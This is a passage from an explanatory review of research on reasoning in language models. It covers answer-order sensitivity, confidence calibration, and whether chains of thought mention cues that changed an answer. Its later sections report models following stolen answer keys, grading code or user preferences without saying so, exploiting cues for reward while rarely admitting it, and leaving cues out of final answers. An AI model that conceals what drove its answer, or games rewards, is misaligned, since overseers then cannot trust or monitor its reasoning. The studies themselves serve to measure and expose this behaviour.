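Ok and colleagues show that combining answers can also make a model repeat the same mistakes more consistently. They used letter probabilities rather than chains of thought, multiplying each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order. This removed about a third of the answer changes caused by reordering the options. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. In about nine out of ten of these newly stable mistakes, the wrong option had already been the model's most frequent choice.

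A vote also leaves the user without an obvious explanation. Suppose a model is asked which of four metals has the lowest melting point, and nine of 15 chains end with tin and six with lead. The system returns tin and shows one of the nine chains. Even if that chain is a faithful account of its own run, it doesn't show that the system chose tin because more chains ended with it, or that six chains ended with a different answer.

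### When reasoning steadies an answer

The gap in probability between a model's two most probable options predicts well whether its answer will flip when the options are reordered. Ok and colleagues measured this gap for 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, using the probabilities of the answer letters in the original order. Given one question whose answer flips and one whose answer doesn't, the one that flips has the smaller gap about 85% of the time in a typical case. The gap was informative even among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so it doesn't only reflect whether the model knows the answer.

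Reasoning should make a model's answers more consistent when it shows that one option is clearly better than the others. If a model works out that 27 × 14 = 378 and only one option is 378, the order of the options hardly matters. But if it compares two plausible diagnoses, they may be no easier to choose between afterwards, and its answer could then depend on which one it discusses first.

High accuracy also limits how often answers can flip, because a question whose answer flips must be answered wrongly in at least one order. If 100 questions are each asked in four orders, a model that gets 95% of the 400 answers right makes 20 mistakes, so it can flip on at most 20 questions. At 75% accuracy or below, it makes at least 100 mistakes, which is enough for every question to flip.

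This may partly explain why GPT-4.1 mini became steadier on MMLU and Llama did not. Reasoning improved their accuracy by similar amounts, from 82% to 89% for GPT and from 59% to 66% for Llama, but Llama's lower accuracy allows far more flips. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT's flip rates were well below the limit both with and without reasoning.

Even after a model has finished reasoning, the order of the options can change which one it picks. In another of Hanna and Feng's experiments, each model reasoned about a question without seeing the options. It was then given its own reasoning and answer, along with the options, and had to pick the closest match. Hanna and Feng changed only the order of the options, so differences in reasoning can't explain changes in the choice. On MMLU, the choice still flipped for 11% of questions with GPT, 15% with Claude, 32% with Qwen and 47%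 with Llama. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen flipped on 27% of questions, compared with 14% when it gave a letter straight away. In many of these cases, the model's answer probably didn't clearly match any one option, so the order could affect the choice.

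## Is a more settled answer more likely to be right?

An answer is more likely to be right when most of a model's separately sampled chains of thought reach it than when the chains disagree. The model's certainty at the end of a single chain is a much weaker sign of correctness, because by then the chain has usually led the model to settle on an answer, whether or not it is right.

### Calibration, ranking and where confidence comes from

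A model is perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps according to group size:

ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

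Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

Good calibration doesn't necessarily help anyone spot mistakes. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A system can withhold its likely mistakes only if its confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The prediction rejection ratio measures this by tracking how quickly the error rate falls as the system withholds its least confident answers, compared with a perfect ordering that withholds every wrong answer first. A perfect ordering scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.

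Confidence itself can come from several places:

- Token confidence is the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer, multiplied together.
- Agreement is the share of sampled chains that end in the most common answer.
- Stated confidence is what the model replies when someone asks how sure it is.

When a model reasons first, its token confidence can differ widely from its agreement across runs. In the earlier example, where the answer matched its chain 98% of the time, token confidence is 98% after any chain, including the rare ones that support C, but agreement over many runs would be only about 79%.

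### What reasoning does to each kind of confidence

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured this difference in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested four open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, with and without a prompt to think step by step, and sampled ten answers per question to measure agreement. The table shows accuracy and rejection ratios for one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B.

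| Questions | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Token confidence, direct | Token confidence, reasoning | Agreement, direct | Agreement, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with figures) | 63.6% | 70.4% | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.345 | 0.684 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level subjects) | 38.1% | 46.0% | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.107 | 0.434 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge about photos) | 55.9% | 52.1% | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.478 |
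| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds of cat and dog) | 79.3% | 76.2% | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.525 | 0.264 |

On MathVista, reasoning made the model more accurate but halved the rejection ratio for token confidence, while the ratio for agreement doubled. Token confidence got worse at separating right from wrong answers for all four models on all four sets of questions. Agreement got better at this for every model on three of the sets but worse for every model on pet breeds. Welch and colleagues describe agreement as robust under reasoning, which seems too strong given that Qwen's rejection ratio for agreement halved on pet breeds.

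Whether reasoning makes errors easier to spot also depends on which confidence measure a user would choose with and without it. On OK-VQA, token confidence from one answer without reasoning (0.525) was a better guide to errors than agreement among ten answers with reasoning (0.478). Welch and colleagues tested seven such measures. If we compare the best of the seven with reasoning to the best without, reasoning made Qwen's errors easier to spot only on MathVista.

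The results for calibration were similar. With reasoning, the expected calibration error (ECE) of agreement fell in all 16 combinations of model and question set, but the ECE of token confidence rose in 13. Agreement was still far from perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 13.5 points for Qwen on MathVista and 33.6 points on MMMU-Pro-Vision.

Training a model to reason had a stronger effect than prompting it to do so. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to write long chains, reached 80.3% accuracy on MathVista, but its token confidence was almost useless, with a rejection ratio of 0.011, compared with 0.767 for agreement. Token confidence lost less on MMMU-Pro-Vision, where its ratio fell from 0.450 to 0.357.

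### Hiding the answer in the chain

Welch and colleagues attribute the loss to what they call implicit answer conditioning. By the time the model writes its final answer, the chain has usually reached a conclusion, so the answer is easy to predict from the text. In one example, the correct answer is 2 inches, but the model answers 3 inches both with and without reasoning. The probability it assigns to 3 inches rises sharply as the chain approaches that conclusion.

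On MathVista, the probability of the final answer rose at nearly the same rate in chains that ended correctly and in chains that did not. This can't fully explain the worse ranking, because adding the same amount to every score would leave their order unchanged, so the size of the rise must also vary between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness. Repetition appears to be one such reason, since token confidence was higher when a chain mentioned its eventual answer more often, even among wrong answers. Length doesn't seem to be the cause, since longer chains had lower confidence.

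Welch and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly on 3,900 OK-VQA questions for which Qwen's chain contained its final answer. They replaced every exact mention of the answer in the chain with a blank, then recalculated the probability of the same answer. Accuracy couldn't affect the comparison because the answers stayed the same. The rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 that token confidence achieved on these questions without reasoning. Blanking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

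Hiding the answer helped much less on MathVista, where it raised the ratio from 0.115 to 0.200, still far below the 0.522 without reasoning. Random blanks lowered it to −0.032. Welch and colleagues suggest that blanks may destroy steps the model needs for the mathematics. A chain can also reveal the answer without stating it, as "12 + 7 =" does. Explicit mentions of the answer account for most of the loss on OK-VQA, but the evidence that they do so in mathematics is weaker.

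Asking the model again in the same conversation made the effect extreme. Welch and colleagues had Qwen reason through and answer 200 MathVista questions several times, with all its earlier reasoning and answers kept in its context. After one round, it gave its answers a probability close to 1. Anyone who asks a model to double-check its answer this way may see the model's certainty rise without getting any new evidence.

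How much reasoning weakens the link between a model's uncertainty and its errors may depend on how developers train the model. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) asked models 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appeared in a photo, and measured how often a wrong "yes" had higher token entropy (a measure of uncertainty) than a correct one, with 0.5 meaning chance. The score was 0.899 for Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning and 0.492 for its Thinking version, but 0.716 for another reasoning model, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking.

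Singal concludes that the training method determines whether answer entropy stops being useful. However, the test had no version of GLM without reasoning, so GLM's score may have fallen too, but by less. The scores are also imprecise, because Qwen-Thinking and GLM gave only 34 and 35 wrong yes answers. In both models, the average token entropy in the chain predicted errors better than answer entropy did, with scores of 0.647 and 0.759. This may be because the model's uncertainty shows up before the chain reaches its conclusion.

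### Longer reasoning and confidence in wrong answers

Researchers can't see the token probabilities of many commercial models, so they often prompt the models to state their confidence instead. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models released around the start of 2025 this way. The models often gave confidence levels above 85%, even when their answers were wrong.

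Mei and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning for two of the models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They looked separately at questions that the models got wrong at every setting. Accuracy on those questions is zero, so the ECE equals the average stated confidence. That confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude from the lowest setting to the highest.

More reasoning therefore made o3-mini more confident in its wrong answers. Its confidence in right answers may have risen too, so its stated confidence didn't necessarily become less useful. Across all questions, more reasoning improved accuracy and calibration on average. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, accuracy rose only slightly, and ECE rose by more than accuracy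 did. If a model doesn't know a date, more reasoning probably won't help it find the date, but could produce arguments for a guess.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report a similar effect in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model read statements from climate reports and guessed whether experts had given them low, medium, high or very high confidence. It overestimated the experts' confidence by 6% without thinking and by 21.3% with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. Accuracy was 41.7% without thinking, peaked at 45.0% with a small budget, dropped to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The test had 300 statements, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, and the small budget's gain over no thinking could be chance. Overestimating the experts' confidence also does not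 necessarily mean that the model was overconfident about its own answers.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) argues that calibration first improves and then gets worse as reasoning gets longer, but its own results don't fit this well. For Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, it reports that expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy. It also reports that confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 percentage points at every reasoning budget. These two results can't both be true of the same answers, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy.

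According to Welch and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found that "slow-thinking" behaviours in a chain of thought can make text-only models' stated confidence better calibrated. Welch and colleagues' own results were mixed. When they asked Qwen3-VL-8B whether its MathVista answers were correct, prompted reasoning raised the rejection ratio from 0.473 to 0.557, but the Thinking version scored only 0.291.

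Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, found that long chains could make models more cautious. They asked models to list every solution to timetabling and arithmetic problems that had several, and then to say how confident they were in the list. As the timetabling problems got harder, models using short chains stayed highly confident even though they found a much smaller share of the solutions, while models using long chains became less confident. Expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was at least 18 points lower with long chains in each of the three model families they tested.

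Only one of those comparisons used the same model, testing Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on and off. The other two compared GPT-4o-mini with o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, so other differences between the models could explain some of the improvement. The open models also remained badly overconfident with long chains, with expected calibration errors above 56 points.

These findings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the chain length a model chooses from the limit someone sets. Models tend to write longer chains for harder questions and to be less confident about them, so an unusually long chain can be a warning sign. But raising the limit for the same question can make the model more confident whether or not its answer improves.

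Mei and colleagues gave a model's chain of thought to a new session of the same model and asked it to find flaws before rating the answer. This made o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 less overconfident, but it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

### Cutting a chain and writing a new ending

Another check is whether a chain reaches the same answer when the model writes its ending again. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each chain after 75% of its tokens and had the model write a new ending. If the same answer came back, they gave that answer more weight in a vote over chains.

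In tests of five open reasoning models on four sets of mathematics and science problems, right answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, 95.5% of right answers recurred, compared with 61.7% of wrong ones. On olympiad-level science problems, the figures were 66.0% and 22.3%. The smallest gap was for Nemotron2-9B on the same science problems, at 45.0% and 37.5%. Bachmann and colleagues had found that right and wrong answers were similarly stable, but their curves covered single problems, whereas these figures are averages.

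A changed answer can be more informative than a repeated one about whether the original answer was right. Suppose GPT-OSS-120B gets a problem right in half its chains, and its right answers recur 95.5% of the time and its wrong ones 61.7%, the average rates on AIME. Then an answer that recurs is right about 61% of the time (0.955 / (0.955 + 0.617)), while an answer that changes was originally right about 11% of the time (0.045 / (0.045 + 0.383)).

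Prefix consistency predicted correctness better than the other measures, such as token confidence and asking the model whether its answer was true, in 15 of the 20 combinations. Its score was typically around 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. In the median case, weighting votes by prefix consistency matched the best accuracy of ordinary majority voting with 4.6 times fewer tokens.

Iwase and colleagues also prove a result for questions with two possible answers. Let π be the share of chains that reach the right answer, and let r_C and r_W be the rates at which right and wrong answers recur. With enough chains, the weighted vote picks the right answer if

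π × r_C > (1 − π) × r_W

This can hold when π is below one half, so the weighted vote could find a right answer that most chains miss. But right answers would have to recur more often than wrong ones, which is unlikely when most chains are wrong. The old and new endings both continue the same partial chain, so answers should switch from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. If right answers are in the minority, those switches affect a larger share of them, so they recur less often than wrong answers.

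The weighted vote can help more when there are three or more possible answers. Suppose 40% of partial chains always lead to the right answer, while the other 60% lead to wrong answer B three times out of four and to wrong answer C otherwise. B wins an ordinary vote by 45% to 40%. The steepest weighting that Iwase and colleagues tried counts an answer eight times as much if it appears in both of a partial chain's endings as it does if it appears in only one. Under that rule, the right answer wins by 0.40 to 0.37 because it always recurs. The same rule would favour a wrong answer if the partial chains leading to it were the consistent ones.

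### Questions with several acceptable answers

If a question has one right answer, the ideal entropy of a model's answers is zero, but if the question is ambiguous, a narrow distribution of answers can be a mistake. Suppose 100 people judge whether one sentence follows from another, and 60 say it is unclear while 40 say it does follow. The entropy of their answers is 0.97 bits. A model that always answers "unclear" is scored as correct because it matches the majority, but its answers don't show that 40% of people disagree.

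*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open reasoning models on three sets of such questions, each judged by 100 people. It compared the models' probabilities with the human answers using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Reasoning brought the models closer to the human distribution in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and question set, though usually only slightly. For Qwen3-30B on the MNLI set, the divergence fell from 0.093 to 0.080, but the model's top answer matched the human majority less often (64.4% instead of 68.8%).

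Chen and colleagues then gave each model the chains that the other models had written. The chain almost completely determined the top answer. On MNLI, all seven models had an accuracy of 60.9% when they read chains from the model Olmo. The chain accounted for about 99% of the variation in accuracy. It accounted for only 9% of the variation in divergence from the human distribution, while the model reading the chain accounted for 83%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because chains often end with an explicit conclusion but give little information about how likely the alternatives are. However, divergence varied little, ranging from 0.070 to 0.086 on MNLI.

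Their method also leaves out disagreement between chains because it reads the probabilities after a single chain. A model might conclude "unclear" in 60% of its chains and "follows" in the other 40%, exactly matching the split among the 100 people. But it could look almost certain after any one chain. Majority voting would remove this match by making the model answer "unclear" nearly every time.

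Voting for one answer is also the wrong approach when the task is to find every valid solution. Guan and colleagues instead pooled all the different solutions from 32 chains by Qwen3-8B. Pooling raised the share of valid timetables found from 10% to 50%, and the share of proposed timetables that were valid from 55% to 74%. On the arithmetic problems, it raised the share of solutions found from 21% to 51% but lowered the share of proposed solutions that were valid from 86% to 73%.

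## Do explanations mention the cues that change an answer?

Chains of thought often leave out a cue that changed the model's answer. Published figures for how often they mention the cue range from under 2% to over 90%, depending on the model, the cue and how researchers count. The experiments behind these figures work much like the invented example in which a line from a metallurgy professor changed a model's answer from lead to tin.

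### How the experiment works

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask the same question with a cue that points to one option, usually a wrong one. They keep the questions on which the model switches to the cued option, since the cue probably caused the switch, and count how many of the chains of thought for those questions mention the cue.

Suppose they do this with 1,000 questions that have four options each. On 100 of them, the model picks the cued option even without the cue, so it can't move there. On the other 900, it keeps its answer 660 times, moves to the cued option 200 times and moves to one of the other two options 40 times. If 72 of the 200 chains mention the professor, the rate is 72 / 200 = 36%.

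Some of those 200 answers would have changed anyway, because a model's answers vary from run to run. The 40 moves to uncued options give an idea of how many. They are spread over two options, about 20 each, so chance probably accounts for about 20 of the moves to the cued option as well. A chain can't fairly be faulted for leaving out a cue that had no effect. Removing the 20 gives 72 / 180 = 40%. In general,

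corrected rate = M / (K − O / (n − 2))

where K is the number of moves to the cued option, M is how many of those chains mention the cue, O is the number of moves to other options, and n is the number of options.

The correction matters most for weak cues. If only 30 answers had moved to the cued option, and five of those chains had mentioned the cue, the raw rate would be 5 / 30 = 17% and the corrected rate 5 / 10 = 50%. The corrected rate can be too high, because the correction assumes that no chain mentions the cue when the answer changes by chance.

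A chain can mention a cue without stating that it influenced the answer. For example, a chain might include "the professor favours C, but let me check", then list the melting points and conclude that the answer is C. Some researchers count this as a mention, while others count only chains that openly rely on the cue.

### From suggested answers to reasoning models

The experiment goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), which tested two kinds of cue on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Turpin and colleagues either reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always A, or added a suggested answer to the prompt. When the cues pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the chains of thought often justified the wrong option without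 mentioning the cue.

Failing to mention a suggested answer is more surprising than failing to mention a pattern in the worked examples. The suggestion appears in the prompt as a sentence that the chain could easily quote. The pattern is never written out, and a model might pick up a tendency to answer A without ever representing the pattern in a form it could put into words.

Turpin and colleagues tested models that wrote chains because a prompt told them to. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Anthropic, tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added six kinds of cue to questions from MMLU and GPQA:

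- somebody's opinion about the answer
- a claim that the model had chosen the answer before
- a visual pattern that picked out the answer
- metadata containing the answer
- grading code that revealed the expected answer
- an answer obtained without authorisation

When the models appeared to rely on a cue, Claude's chain mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%, according to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The chains that left out the cue tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Both models also mentioned cues less often on GPQA, the harder set, which makes the chain less useful for checking answers that readers can't verify themselves.

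Chen, Benton and colleagues also tested whether chains become more informative with more outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model only for its final answer. This could plausibly happen because a model that has to solve harder problems may need to write down more of what it uses. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the improvement as modest and says it levelled off. When training instead led models to exploit cues for reward, their chains mentioned this less than 2% of the time. In both cases the reward depended on the answer, so the model had nothing to gain directly from mentioning the cue.

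These cues were also easy to use. *Reasoning for No Reason* points out that a model could repeat the answer it had been given without producing a chain of thought. The low rates may therefore not carry over to tasks in which a model must work through the information step by step before using it.

### Twelve open models

Young extended the experiment to 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 300 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA. At temperature 0, each model answered every question once without a cue and once with each of six cues modelled on the earlier ones. For each question, all six cues pointed to the same wrong option. The visual cue moved that option to position A, and the other five added text to the prompt.

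The five text cues moved answers to the cued option 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the chains of thought in these cases and was instructed to look for reliance on the cue, not just a passing mention. It classified 69.7% of them as acknowledging the cue, and Young calls this percentage the faithfulness rate. The second column comes from a separate keyword search, described below.

| Model | Chain acknowledges the cue | Cue words in the thinking but not the final answer |
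|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 88.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 23.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 19.6% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 36.9% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 32.6% |

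Model size explained little of the variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think are about the same size, but their rates differ by almost 25 points. Young suggests that training matters more, partly because the newer DeepSeek and Qwen models scored higher than the older ones. That is plausible, but it rests on two pairs of models that differ in many other ways, and no experiment trained the same model in different ways.

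Young didn't correct for chance, but the visual cue allows a rough estimate of its effect. That cue added no text and produced only 186 moves in about 6,000 runs. If chance also caused around 186 of the moves under each text cue, the rate for the weakest text cue, the claim about a previous answer, would rise from 35.5% to about 50%. The rate for the strongest, the stolen answer key, would rise only from 79.4% to about 84%. Reordering the options can itself change an answer, so 186 is not a clean measure of chance. Still, the difference between the two rates may partly reflect how many answers each cue really moved.

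### Cues that appear in the thinking but not in the answer

Many readers see only the final answer, so it also matters where a model mentions the cue. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for cue-related words separately in the thinking text and the final answer of 10,506 responses that gave the cued wrong option. The words appeared only in the thinking in 55.4% of responses, in both places in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the final answer in 0.5%.

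The four models with the highest acknowledgment rates were also among those whose final answers most often left the cue out. GPT-OSS-120B was the extreme case, with cue words in 93% of its thinking texts but in none of its 819 final answers, so someone who could read only the answers would learn nothing about the cues.

In *Lie to Me*, Young calls this systematic suppression, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The prompt asked the model to select exactly one answer, so a model that replies with a letter and a sentence has little room to discuss what influenced it. The thinking text usually runs to thousands of tokens, which gives a keyword search many more chances to find a match. Some keywords, such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", are ordinary words that can appear for unrelated reasons. The gap is too large for these factors to explain fully, particularly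 with a distinctive word like "professor", but a model may leave a cue out of a short answer without concealing it.

### Asking the model about the cue afterwards

If a chain of thought leaves out a cue, the model may never have registered it. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried to test this with eleven models. The models answered MMLU questions that either tagged a wrong option as verified or stated that a user who is usually right favoured it. Mehta then asked them whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them.

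The models mentioned the cue in 394 of 1,908 responses (20.7%) when given an ordinary instruction to think step by step. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2, 7.0% for Claude Opus 4 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When asked afterwards, the models answered in 99.4% of cases that they had noticed the cue. Mehta concludes that they had seen the cues and deliberately left them out.

That conclusion is hard to support. The follow-up question came in the same conversation, so the model could reread the original question after seeing the word "hints". A yes shows that the model can find the cue when asked to look for it, but not that the cue influenced its first answer. Mehta also acknowledges that the follow-up question may have encouraged models to say yes.

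The 20.7% also covers every response, including those in which the model ignored the cue. In one of Mehta's examples, a tag marks "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "Gross Domestic Product" and doesn't mention the tag. This counts as a failure to acknowledge the tag, even though the tag didn't change the answer and there was no influence to report.

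In Mehta's table of outcomes, 3,008 responses did not mention the cue. This total covers both the ordinary prompt and a second one that told models their reasoning was being monitored. About 70% of these responses were correct, and only 382 (13%) gave the wrong option that the cue pointed to, which is the kind of case the original experiment was designed to find.

The follow-up answers for those cases are also puzzling. Mehta classifies 317 of the 382 as denials, but the reported percentages imply that models denied noticing the cue only about 33 times across both prompts. Since the question asked about both noticing and influence, many models may have said they noticed the cue but denied that it influenced them. If so, the models' own reports were least reliable in these cases.

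Telling models that their reasoning was being monitored made little difference to how often they mentioned the cue (21.8%). Instructing them to check for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%. But when Mehta gave the same instruction with questions that contained no cue, the models still appeared to report one in 68.2% of responses. That figure may be too high, because Mehta counted mentions by searching for words such as "hint" and "metadata", which would also count a reply that said "I see no hints or metadata".

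In a separate test, models told to report cues had an accuracy of 27.7%, compared with 43.6% without the instruction, and followed the cue in 53.2% of responses, compared with 29.5%. Drawing attention to a cue may make a model more likely to use it. But Mehta didn't match the questions between the two conditions, so harder questions could also explain part of the drop in accuracy.

### Cues that help

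Most of these experiments use misleading cues, because a move to a wrong answer is easy to attribute to the cue. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) also tested helpful cues, using 445 logic puzzles. R1's chains of thought explicitly acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases, but acknowledged fewer than 2% of the helpful hints.

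A misleading hint conflicts with the rest of the model's reasoning, so a chain of thought that addresses the conflict will usually have to mention the hint. A helpful hint agrees with the rest of the reasoning, so the chain can reach the same answer without mentioning it. If the model would have solved the puzzle the same way without the hint, nothing is missing from its explanation.

But Cornish and Rogers found that R1 rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful hint. The hint apparently affected its reasoning, even though the chain hardly ever mentioned it. An experiment that keeps only changed answers would miss this effect whenever R1 would have reached the right answer without the hint. Even if a user tests a model with misleading cues and finds that its chains nearly always mention them, the chains may not mention helpful ones.

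### Cues that arrive through tools

Models increasingly work as agents that can search email, open documents or look up stored notes about a user, so a cue can reach the model in a tool's output instead of the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built a test called FACE-Eval to find out whether the cue's location changes what the chain mentions, and they report it in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*.

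The test contains 5,000 prompts with a cue and 100 without. The cues reveal a user's preference, such as liberal or conservative politics. Each preference appears either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer it. The same text appears either in the user's message or in the output of a tool. Gema and colleagues wrote the tool call into the transcript beforehand, so the models didn't decide to look anything up.

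In one case, a user in Ohio wants to speak at a meeting about resettling 200 Afghan refugees and asks which arguments to mention. A tool returns old messages in which the user asks about volunteering with refugees and says it was wrong to abandon Afghan allies. In its chain of thought, GPT-OSS-120B writes that the advice should be balanced and never mentions the user's views. Its final answer is a one-sided guide to supporting the resettlement that ends by appealing for a yes vote.

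The chain does contain traces of the cue. It refers to "evidence from other places like Cleveland" and to the International Rescue Committee, both of which appear in the old messages. A careful reader who could see the tool output might make the connection. Gema and colleagues still count the case as unreported, because they require more than a mention of the cue: the chain must state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference.

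One study tested 15 open models with between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Among answers that matched the user's preference, every model stated a decision to follow that preference less often when the cue came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also stated the decision less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material.

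Differences in formality or clarity alone do not explain these results. Text from a tool looks more formal than a user's message, so Gema and colleagues also put the summary in the user's message, formatted like a stored profile. Models still followed tool cues silently more often than these formatted cues in 14 of 15 cases. To check whether raw material was simply harder to understand, they compared it with summaries that models had rated as equally clear, and an estimated gap of 13–14 points remained.

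It is less clear how often the cue caused the answer. Between 43% and 58% of answers matched the preference, depending on how the cue was given. Each scenario appears with cues for both opposing sides, so a model that chose a side regardless of the cue would match it half the time. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue. But because sampling is random, the model might have taken a side in some of those cases on another run, even without the cue.

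Asking models to be more open had mixed results. One prompt told them to name the source of every relevant piece of information and state how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tool cues and user cues in the rate of silent following (following a cue without mentioning it) for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models silently followed user cues more often, so their chains of thought hadn't become more informative.

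When the 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS went from medium to high reasoning effort, its chains became about six times as long, and the share of answers that followed the preference without the chain stating that decision fell by 5 to 12 points. The answers followed the preference about as often as before, but the chains stated the decision more often. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling showed no such general decline, but their chains grew much less. Some of the GPT-OSS improvement may have come from the grader having more text in which to find a sentence that counted as stating the decision.

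### Which cues models mention most

In *Lie to Me*, chains most often mentioned the cues that involved breaking rules. The rates were 79.4% for an answer from a stolen key and 77.7% for one from a grading system, compared with 69.9% for metadata, 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for the claim about a previous answer. Young suggests that training encourages models to point out unethical behaviour. The wording could also explain the difference, since the stolen-key cue included an open instruction to use the information.

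The professor's position in this ranking depends on whether a chain has to rely on the cue or only mention it. In the later keyword search, only 2.4% of responses that followed the professor had no cue words in either the thinking or the answer. So the chains almost always mentioned the professor, but the grader judged that only about half of them relied on the professor's opinion. In the others, the model may have mentioned the professor and then argued independently for the same option.

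Mehta found a different order. Models mentioned a textbook's supposed answer in 71.8% of responses, a user's opinion in 43.6% and a metadata tag in 40.0%. Each figure comes from 110 responses, so the last two are too close to rank. Still, models mentioned metadata much less often, relative to appeals to authority, than they did in Young's experiment. There is no sign of a ranking that holds across different wordings and ways of counting.

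The more consistent pattern is that explanations mention a cue more often when it is stated outright. This held for every model in FACE-Eval, and it fits the contrast in Turpin and colleagues' work between a suggested answer and a pattern in the examples. Explanations may be least likely to mention the cues that are hardest for a reader to spot in the prompt.

### Why rates from different studies don't compare

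Five studies report how often DeepSeek-R1 mentions the cues that change its answers. In one of them, *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) used cues such as a Stanford professor's opinion and measured how often the model described the cue's influence when it switched its answer.

| Study | Questions and cues | Responses counted | Rate for R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
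| Chen, Benton and colleagues | MMLU and GPQA, six kinds of cue | Answers that relied on the cue | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | MMLU, cues such as a professor's opinion | Answers that switched to the cue | 59% |
| Young | MMLU and GPQA, five text cues | Answers that moved to the cue | 74.8% |
| Mehta | MMLU, a metadata tag or a user's opinion | All responses to questions with a cue | 32.3% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Logic puzzles, harmful hints | Puzzles with such a hint | 94.6% |
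| Cornish and Rogers | Logic puzzles, helpful hints | Puzzles with such a hint | Under 2% |

Young attributes R1's acknowledgement rate, about twice that in the first study, to more explicit cues, a less demanding grading standard and possible changes to the version of R1 available online. The average also depends on the mix of cues, because cues that change more answers count for more. In Young's experiment, the two rule-breaking cues had the highest acknowledgement rates and accounted for 59% of all changed answers.

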